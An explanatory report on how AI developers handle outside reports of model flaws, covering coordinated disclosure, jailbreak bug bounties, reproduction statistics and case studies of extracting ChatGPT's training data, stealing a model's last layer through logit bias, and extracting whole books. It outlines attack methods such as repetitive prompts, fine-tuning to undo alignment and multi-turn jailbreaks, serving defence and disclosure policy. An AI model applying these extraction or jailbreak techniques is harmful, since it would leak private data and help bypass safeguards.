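# How AI developers handle outside reports of model flaws: bug bounties, fixes and joint advisories

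## How a developer handles an outside report of a flaw in its AI model

In a flaw report, an outsider tells an AI developer how one of its deployed models, or the safeguards around it, fails. The outsider may be an academic, a professional security tester, a government institute or a customer who found the flaw by chance. Some reports concern private data that a model reveals. Others concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an e-mail, and a model that reads them follows them against its user's interest. Many concern jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block, such as help with making a weapon. Researchers call a jailbreak universal when it works on a whole class of harmful requests.

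Most people use a large model over the internet, while it runs on the developer's servers. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. The developer often adds a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that look harmful. After a report arrives, much of the developer's work is choosing whether to change the classifier, the weights, or something cruder, such as a list of forbidden phrases.

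### Where coordinated disclosure comes from

AI developers took their procedure for outside reports from software security, where the custom is coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw tells the vendor first, and the two agree when to publish. *The CERT Guide to CVD* says that its publisher, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC), has brokered such agreements since its founding in 1988. The finder and vendor keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, so that attackers don't learn of it before a fix exists. The period is limited because a flaw known only to the vendor may stay open for years. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the process to two questions that every participant keeps asking, which are what to do with the knowledge, and who else needs it and when. The case ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody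 else needs to know.

Vendors can delay acting on a report, so some finders set deadlines. The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they fix it in time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install the fix before publishing the details. The 90 days shrink to seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) counted 10 extensions in 2,103 cases and credited the policy with a 40% faster response from one vendor over seven years. This evidence comes from Google itself, and the faster response is for only one vendor, but the direction is plausible. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it tells the public within about a week that a report exists, naming the vendor, the product and the date the 90 days run out (Willis, 2025).

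A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports within a stated scope. Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* traces the practice to 1995, when Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security bugs in a test version of its browser. The idea became popular in 2004, when Mozilla began to pay $500 for critical security bugs.

A disclosure programme is more basic than a bounty. It is a standing public offer to receive reports and deal with them, whether or not it pays for them. Britain's Ministry of Justice runs one without paying because of how it is funded, according to its *Vulnerability disclosure policy*. A developer can also have a bounty but no disclosure programme, which can shut out some finders because a bounty may admit only selected people and bind them to a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave,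 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic ran bounties for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but that a finder whom neither company admitted, or who would not sign an NDA, had no safe way to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find or test for jailbreaks themselves, so they are parties to the dispute.

In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how far the procedure for software flaws could be used for AI. Robert Kirk of UK AISI and Kate S of the NCSC wrote the article, AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. They welcomed both programmes that pay for reports of "safeguard bypasses" and programmes that only receive them. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* reports that they gave the two kinds separate names. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC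 Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define the scope clearly, deal with weaknesses already known in-house before inviting outside reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting reports takes a lot of staff time and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open three problems that a developer meets as soon as a real report comes in: how to mitigate a bypass, how to judge its severity without knowing where customers have deployed the model, and what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models.

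### A report arrives

In a hypothetical case, Ines, a researcher with no tie to the developer, finds a jailbreak that gets a chat model to explain part of how to make a toxic chemical. It has worked in three of her sixty attempts.

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is a useful standard for what should happen next. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the US National Security Agency and cyber agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. It covers software and online services in general, so an AI developer has to work out some steps itself.

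Ines first needs a secure channel for her report. NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit* recommends a dedicated e-mail address or web form, so that the report reaches people who can fix the problem. CISA and its partners also recommend a text file, called security.txt, that lists where to send reports. They advise keeping reports away from customer support, where staff may overlook or leak them. A jailbreak report needs extra care because Ines's transcripts contain the dangerous answers.

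AI companies do not always have a channel for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's products and found a thumbs-down button that sends no acknowledgement and has no space to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of chemical-weapon instructions, to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. He received only an automated reply.

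Ines is luckier, because someone on the developer's security staff acknowledges her report within two to three business days, as CISA and its partners suggest, and gives her a case number. She and the developer agree on how to exchange material and how long she will keep quiet about the flaw. She will also want to know whether the developer offers safe harbour, a promise not to sue her or close her account over good-faith research.

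Next, an analyst on the security staff triages the report, deciding whether it is in scope, whether anyone has sent it before, and how urgent it is. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain that this is harder than for ordinary software because everyone expects a model to make mistakes. One spam message that gets past a filter is little evidence of a flaw, but an easily repeated way around the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs are unacceptable even once. Ines's three successes in sixty would hardly matter if she had got the model to swear, but for a toxic chemical the analyst has to ask a chemist whether the answers are correct and whether they go beyond a textbook, and then place the case on a severity scale. The developer usually makes that judgement alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a company that advertises its safeguards has a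 motive to understate severity, and they want an appeal to an independent expert.

### Reproducing an attack that works one time in twenty

An engineer then has to reproduce the flaw. With most software bugs, she can do this by following the reported steps. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next.

Suppose the engineer makes ten attempts, gets ten refusals and closes the case. If the attack succeeds 5% of the time, each attempt fails with probability 0.95 and all ten fail with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a test of that size will more likely than not miss the flaw. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts at success rate *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once, the engineer needs 0.95^*n* to fall to 0.05, which gives *n*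 = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so she has to make 59 attempts.

Even 59 attempts may be too few, because the true rate may not be 5%. Three successes in sixty attempts are consistent with any rate between roughly 1% and 14%, at 95% confidence. If the rate is 1%, 59 attempts have only a 45% chance of showing the flaw, and the engineer needs 299 for a 95% chance. So if the engineer can't reproduce the flaw, a careful developer writes back to Ines before rejecting her report.

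All these figures depend on the attempts being independent and equally likely to succeed. If the engineer sets the model to return its single most probable answer every time, sixty attempts may all give the same answer and so count as only one. If the developer's monitoring flags an account after twenty suspicious prompts, later prompts are less likely to succeed than earlier ones. The test comes closer to meeting these conditions when the engineer uses fresh sessions, unflagged accounts and the settings that real users have.

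The model may also have changed since Ines wrote. Cattell and colleagues note that most consumer models are closed services whose users cannot see which version they are using. Ines should therefore send her exact prompts, the dates and settings, and the number of failures as well as successes. An engineer can also use a unique identifier, as suggested in the UK paper, to find the conversation in which the safeguard failed. An older Georgetown University analysis, CSET's *Securing AI*, had already urged finders to supply working demonstrations of machine-learning flaws, because such flaws are harder for defenders to confirm without exploiting them.

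### Containment, classifier retraining and model retraining

Once the engineer has seen the jailbreak work, the developer has to address it. The unwanted answer comes from the model's weights as a whole, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, altering its architecture or redefining its purpose as possible remedies, all of them slow. Developers therefore tend to start with whatever they can do immediately, then move on to slower measures.

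Containment means acting quickly outside the model, by adding a filter rule that catches the wording Ines used, disabling a feature or, at the extreme, withdrawing the model. The safeguards engineer on duty can add a filter rule, but the head of the product must decide whether to switch off a feature that customers pay for, and senior executives must decide whether to withdraw a model. This is why CISA and its partners want developers to set out in advance how a report is escalated. Containment can be very fast. The law firm Burges Salmon recounts that OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day after the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. But CAISI's attack combined a hijack of the AI agent with conventional software flaws, which can be fixed with conventional patches. A developer would probably need longer than a day to deal with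 a pure jailbreak.

Retraining the classifier doesn't change the main model. The safeguards team writes or generates many variants of Ines's technique, with other wordings, languages and chemicals, and mixes in harmless requests that look similar. It then trains the classifier to tell the two apart. Setting the threshold is difficult because a stricter classifier also blocks more requests from chemistry students.

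Retraining the main model changes its weights so that the model itself refuses. Research leaders decide whether to retrain, since it competes with other work for computing power and a place in the release schedule. Every behaviour of the model depends on the same weights, so the developer then has to repeat its safety and capability tests. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe deciding when to retrain as a balance between tolerating a degraded system, introducing new failures through the update, and keeping the service running.

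| Response | Speed | Cost | Side effects | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Hours to days | Little engineering for a filter rule; lost service for a withdrawal | Crude rules block innocent requests that share the wording | Rewordings of the attack; the model's own behaviour |
| Classifier retraining | Days to weeks | Example data, a small training run, checks for wrongful blocks | More refusals of legitimate requests | Techniques unlike the training examples; any use of the model without the classifier |
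| Model retraining | Weeks to months, often until the next release | A larger training run and a full round of tests | Shifts in unrelated behaviour; possible new flaws | Techniques nobody has found yet; old copies of the weights |

The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude, since developers seldom publish how long a repair took or what it cost. In practice, developers combine the measures. For example, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities when it tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to Burges Salmon, OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and its classifier training.

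An outside report is more useful for some of these repairs than for others. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that with some methods defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true if Google means repairs to the model's underlying behaviour and its critics mean repairs to the layers around it. But the critics' argument is stronger in practice, because a developer can use a report to block the technique within a week even if a lasting repair takes a year.

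A block of this kind makes attacks harder but doesn't end them. Computer Weekly reported in December 2025 that UK AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models and several hours in later ones. That is progress, but several hours is not long for a determined attacker.

Before closing the case, the developer has to test the fix, and CISA and its partners advise sharing it with the finder so that she can test it too. For a jailbreak that worked 5% of the time before the fix, ten clean attempts are almost no evidence of success, because they would occur 60% of the time even if the fix had done nothing. Fifty-nine clean attempts would occur less than 5% of the time at the old rate, so they are decent evidence that something has changed. Three hundred clean attempts would occur about 5% of the time if the rate were 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so they show only that the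 rate is probably below 1%. A jailbreak that still works once in a thousand tries would fail all 300 attempts 74% of the time, yet an attacker who can automate a thousand tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

As before, independence matters, and so does the choice of prompts. A filter rule that matches Ines's exact sentence will block that sentence every time but may miss a paraphrase. The test therefore needs variants that the developer kept out of the classifier's training data.

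### Payment and publication

If Ines reported through a bounty, the developer now decides what to pay her, based on the programme's scope and the severity its own staff assigned. If she used a disclosure programme, she may get only thanks and a credit. CISA and its partners treat bounties as optional, but they advise against blanket NDAs and silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a flaw without disclosing it.

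A silent fix is unusually easy for an AI company. The developer changes its servers overnight, and Ines can no longer reproduce her finding. Her saved transcripts and the developer's acknowledgement are then the only evidence that the flaw existed.

Ines and the developer decide together when to publish. The usual document is an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, who is affected and what the vendor has done. CISA and its partners want it to include the affected versions, the root cause, any signs of exploitation, and an identifier from CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Several of these fields are hard to fill in for a jailbreak. Users cannot see version numbers, and giving "the weights" as the root cause explains little. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability by its harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a model that explains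 toxic chemistry does not obviously harm any of these. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues could name only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems.

A larger difficulty is that the technique may also work on other companies' models. Majumdar and colleagues note that AI failures can transfer between models and that several parties may have to act. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, classes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems for the same reason. If Ines publishes once her developer has fixed its model, she may give attackers a method that works on competitors' models. Someone has to warn those companies before she publishes. She can do it herself if her agreement with the developer allows it, or she can go through a coordinator. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC can review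 an AI flaw report and arrange disclosure with all the affected developers. Involving more parties makes it more likely that details of the flaw will leak before the embargo ends.

Flaws are even harder to handle when a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, because no one can recall the copies. A disclosure deadline like Project Zero's delays publication so that fewer systems are vulnerable when the details come out. This works even better for a hosted model than for ordinary software, since the fix reaches every user at once and the extra 30 days for installing it have little purpose. With downloaded weights, the delay protects only those who choose to install the corrected version, and a person who wants the harmful output will keep the old one.

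Embargoes may also no longer keep flaws secret. In April 2026, a participant on a mailing list for open-source security argued that vendors should treat any software flaw found with a language model as already public, because the next person to ask a similar question will find it too (quoted in Lang, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). The argument was about ordinary software, but something similar may be true of jailbreaks. Research by a co-author of *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If Ines's method is similar, a long embargo mostly keeps it from people who would not have misused it.

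Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise that would suit her case. The prompts and harmful answers stay secret, but she may describe her work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. She may tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw at any time.

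## ChatGPT's memorised training data and a 90-day deadline, 2023

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, and it stores some of that text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. This becomes a security flaw when outsiders can extract the stored text, because the collection includes people's contact details, copyrighted books and other material the developer never meant to release. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities extracted such text from ChatGPT. They gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing, the customary period in software security. That was enough time to block their method but not to remove the text from the model.

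### From an odd reply to a report

According to the team's own account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on a different paper on 11 July 2023 when he noticed that a certain kind of prompt made ChatGPT behave strangely. The team didn't understand what they had until 31 July, when they ran a first analysis and found long stretches of the output in The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company, and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft.

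The attack used a repetitive request to make the model drop its chatbot style and produce web-style text, some of it copied from the training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) mention in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that several other researchers found the same trick in early August, and they link to a Twitter post about it. None of those researchers realised that the output was training data. The method was therefore already public before the embargo began, and the team kept secret only that it revealed training data. That was probably still worth doing, since someone who thinks the output is nonsense has no reason to search it for phone numbers.

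### Proving that the text was a copy

A model can also invent a convincing phone number or legal notice, so the team had to show that ChatGPT was copying. Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, the researchers combined four large public training sets into nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and built an index to search it quickly. They counted an output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared verbatim in that collection. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.) To choose the threshold, they compared the collection with news articles too recent to be in it. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap ran longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that to be safe.

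With $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses. In 16.9% of these outputs, they found real personal information, meaning information that also appeared in their web collection.

The count of 10,000 is probably too low. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web, while the automatic check had caught only 70. The total amount ChatGPT had memorised is much less certain. A standard statistical method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but the researchers considered this a very poor estimate because they had so few samples. They preferred an estimate of hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text, which assumes that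 ChatGPT's output would follow the same curve as that of GPT-Neo, a much smaller open model.

Ordinary testing would have missed nearly all of this memorisation. When the researchers prompted ChatGPT with random snippets from the web, only 0.02% of the tokens in its replies belonged to a memorised passage. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. The difference is probably due to alignment, the later stage of training that teaches a model to chat and to refuse some requests.

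The team checked this with the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already revealed. Given the beginning of each passage, ChatGPT reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the sibling model. ChatGPT had produced all of these passages under attack, so the text was in its weights. Alignment had only made the model unlikely to reproduce it when prompted normally.

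### Why blocking the prompt was not a fix

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes an exploit, which is a particular attack (here, the repetitive request), from a vulnerability, which is the underlying weakness that makes an attack possible. ChatGPT had memorised a lot of its training data and could slip out of its chat behaviour, and the researchers count both as vulnerabilities. They compare this to a website that passes visitors' input to its database without checking it. A firewall that rejects any message containing "drop table" will stop one well-known way of deleting data but leave the site open to other commands.

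Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data* reported that OpenAI blocked the exploit but did not fix the vulnerability. Nasr and colleagues thank the company for working with them on mitigation but don't describe what it changed. Security Affairs also wrote that OpenAI had either trained the model to refuse such requests or filtered them out. This looks like a misreading, because the researchers had only named those measures as easy ways to stop the attack.

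Later work suggests that the memorised text was still there. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, present two attacks that undo a model's alignment. They used these attacks to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar products. One attack used fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. Cooper (2026) recalls in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the team fine-tuned ChatGPT and then got it to reproduce pieces of New York Times articles. A filter for repetitive prompts does not stop this kind of attack.

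Blocking a prompt only contains the problem, and even retraining the model to refuse the prompt would leave the stored text in place. To remove the text, OpenAI would probably have had to train a new model differently, and it is not obvious how. Nasr and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT memorised so much because OpenAI had trained it several times over on the same data. The makers of the Pythia models had tried a coarse method of removing duplicates from training data, but it reduced memorisation only slightly. Further training does not reliably erase memorised text either, because a model may need several passes through new data before it forgets, and alignment is usually far shorter than the original training.

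A 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that the vendor can finish a repair in about that time, but OpenAI could not. Publishing on schedule was still reasonable because the trick was already circulating and companies considering training models on private records needed the warning. But attackers also learned that ChatGPT held memorised data worth extracting by other means.

### A flaw that the developers could close

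Several of the same researchers soon reported another flaw, and developers could do much more about this one. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a paying customer could work out the last layer of a hosted model from its answers. The weakness was in the programming interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model.

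For each prompt *p*, a model computes a list of *h* internal numbers, *g*(*p*). The last layer is a matrix **W** that turns them into *l* scores, one for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = **W** · *g*(*p*)

The vocabulary is much larger than the internal list. GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, has about 100,000 tokens, while *h* is typically a few thousand. The lists of scores are therefore very long, but they all lie in a space of only *h* dimensions. Once an outsider has collected more than *h* of them, every new list is a combination of earlier ones, and the point where this starts gives *h*, the model's width. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the method returned 2,047. A little more algebra on the same lists also gives **W**, up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

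No company let customers see the full list of scores. But OpenAI and Google offered one setting that returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and another, called logit bias, that let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the list by using the two settings together. They recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800.

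The disclosure was unusually cooperative, and one of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. The company gave permission before the researchers extracted anything from its models, and then confirmed their numbers. The researchers deleted the data afterwards and, at OpenAI's request, kept the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo out of the paper. The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says they notified the vulnerable services in December 2023. Google changed its interface after 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers published later that month.

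Both companies restricted the use of the two settings together. This blocked the cheap version of the attack, though a determined customer could still learn the scores from logit bias alone, at roughly ten times the cost. The companies could have removed logit bias entirely, but some customers use it to keep a model's output in a fixed format. Adding random noise to the scores would have made the models less useful, and limiting suspicious queries would have required recording every customer's queries. Anthropic did not need a fix because it had never offered logit bias.

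The last layer and the memorised text are both part of the model's weights, but they get out in different ways. The last layer leaked through numbers and controls that the developers offered as extras. Because the developers run the code that provides these extras, they could withdraw the combination from every customer at once and know exactly which requests they had ruled out. Memorised text comes out in the model's ordinary answers. A developer can't stop a chatbot from producing text, list all the prompts that might lead to a given passage, or isolate the passage in the weights and delete it.

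Interfaces still produce new leaks. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) describes one that exposed models' hidden reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Whole books, two years later

Memorisation was still a problem in the products of 2025. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Two of the models complied only after a jailbreak. The researchers counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words, a stricter test than the 50-token minimum used in 2023. As a control, they tried the same procedure on a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and it failed.

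For the first Harry Potter book, their best runs gave these results:

| Model | Jailbreak | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they used different settings for each model and report single runs. Harry Potter was also an extreme case, and most of their experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1's low figure reflects its refusals more than its memory. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers got more of the text when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals.

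The researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and promised to wait 90 days. They list only the first three as having acknowledged the report. On 29 November they noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app. That may have been a routine retirement, since the model dated from February, and the researchers don't claim that their report caused it. When the deadline ran out on 9 December, their procedure still worked on some systems, though they don't say which. They published in January 2026.

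An output filter can help here, and Google has one. In early runs, Gemini stopped after a while and returned an empty reply with a link to its rules on reciting copyrighted material, until the researchers found settings that avoided this. But such a filter has to recognise the protected text, which is easier for a famous novel than for a stranger's phone number.

Developers also have a legal reason to say little about such reports, because a frank advisory about memorised books could become evidence against them in a copyright case. In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". A Munich court disagreed in November 2025, finding in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that training had stored works in the model's parameters and that this infringed copyright, according to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*.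 OpenAI has appealed.

### A disputed follow-up

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported even more extraction, this time by fine-tuning, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave the models summaries of books left out of this training. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books. In their ethics statement they call responsible disclosure necessary, but they don't mention telling any developer before they published.

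Cooper, who also co-wrote the 2023, 2024 and January 2026 papers, disputes the headline figure. Liu and colleagues counted any match of five words or more and pooled the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The usual minimum for claiming memorisation is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The team's summaries also contained names, events and phrases from the books, which a capable model could use to rebuild short matches without having memorised anything.

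Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words they counted came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from matches of more than 50. But Cooper accepts that the longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are real extraction. For a few books, long matches make up most of the result. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words.

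Liu and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public. On their measure, the original model reproduced as much as 92% of a book. The version trained to follow instructions reproduced 10.5–24.5%, which rose to 49.7–80.3% after fine-tuning. The five-word threshold probably inflates all these numbers. Still, the fall and recovery fit what Nasr and colleagues had seen in 2023, when ChatGPT failed to continue passages it had produced under attack.

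The dispute matters to a developer judging a report of memorised text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a verbatim match does not by itself prove memorisation, because a model can also reproduce text it never trained on, most obviously when the prompt supplies it. A tester can check for this by running the same procedure on text from outside the training data and seeing how often it seems to succeed. The developer can run this check properly because it knows what the model trained on, while an outsider can only approximate it by choosing books published after the model's training ended.

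## Bounties for universal jailbreaks at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024–2026

OpenAI's first bug bounty, which opened in 2023 with a top reward of $20,000, excluded the behaviour of its models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company explained that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". ChatGPT's memorised text is a good example. But a company can pay for reports of a flaw it can't fix at once if it defines in advance what counts as finding one. Anthropic wrote such a rule in August 2024, and OpenAI in July 2025. Both pay for universal jailbreaks, chiefly those that produce help with biological or chemical weapons.

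Anthropic already ran an invite-only bounty for safety flaws in its released models when its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

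### Questions, rubrics and a clean chat

The company first draws up a fixed list of harmful questions, between five and ten in the programmes so far. To win the top reward, an entrant needs one technique that makes the model answer all of them. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic cares about the whole list because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak is therefore most dangerous if it works reliably on question after question.

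The company also has to grade the answers, since a jailbroken model may ramble or leave out what matters. Anthropic's staff put each question to a version of the model without safety training. Another model turns that version's answers into a rubric, a checklist of key facts, and a grading model counts how many of them the entrant obtained. An answer passes if it scores at least half of the average for the version without safety training. For example, if that version usually covers ten points on the checklist, the entrant needs at least five.

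Both companies choose who may enter and require entrants to sign an NDA. For the programme described in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI wanted people with experience in security, chemical or biological risk, or red teaming (attacking a system to test it).

OpenAI also requires entrants to start a new conversation and use a single jailbreaking prompt for all the questions. This makes a report easy to reproduce, but attackers don't have to follow the rule. Some entrants in Anthropic's 2024 test worked up to a harmful request over several messages, and an attack like that would probably not win OpenAI's main prize.

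The top reward has more than tripled since the first programme:

| Date | Company and target | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, prototype safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, public demonstration | 8 | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Probably 8 | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
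| By January 2026 | Anthropic, later safeguards | 8 | $35,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 in the Codex Desktop app | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | 5 for GPT-5.5 | $50,000 |

### Anthropic's first test

The safeguards Anthropic tested in 2024 were two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and another that checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to allow and what to block. For example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

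Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours, and the paper's headline figure is a cautious "over 3,000". Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail the unguarded model gave. Because rewards rose with the number of questions answered, Anthropic still paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work.

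Anthropic investigated one report that had looked like a universal jailbreak and found a bug that let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged its answer. The company did not count this as a failure of the classifier. That is fair when judging the classifier itself, but the distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker.

The result also depends on how strictly Anthropic defined success. When an answer needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's, nine reports had answers to more than six of the ten questions. When it had to match the unguarded model's in full, no report had more than five. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the all-or-nothing goal because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial successes and publish them, but the headline result was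 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues reply that the best reports mostly succeeded by exploiting the grading rubric. Some entrants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. Others got the model to write answers so long that they covered many of the rubric's points. This is a reasonable defence of the classifiers, but it also means that the rubric measured danger only roughly.

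More importantly, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too many refusals for a commercial product. Anthropic built a more lenient version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on automated jailbreak attempts. Claude alone blocked 14% of them, and with the new classifiers it blocked more than 95%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

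### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone try to break its classifiers for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic web post that shares its title with the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart in the post gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so more people probably tried.

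Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova found the only jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic considered another borderline because the entrant had to feed the model parts of one answer and rework the method for some other questions. The company had promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions by any means. It decided to reward the other two winners too, bringing the total to $55,000.

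Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, and the first complete success came on the sixth. The money may have attracted better attackers, or the attackers may have needed a few days to succeed.

Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Entrants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to test it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the system. Both points are fair, but real attackers have more than a week and can keep a successful method to themselves.

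### What later bounties found

In 2025, Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for attacks on new classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). That programme ended on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to one for its new model, Claude Opus 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) how well four versions of the classifiers resisted attacks by bounty hunters.

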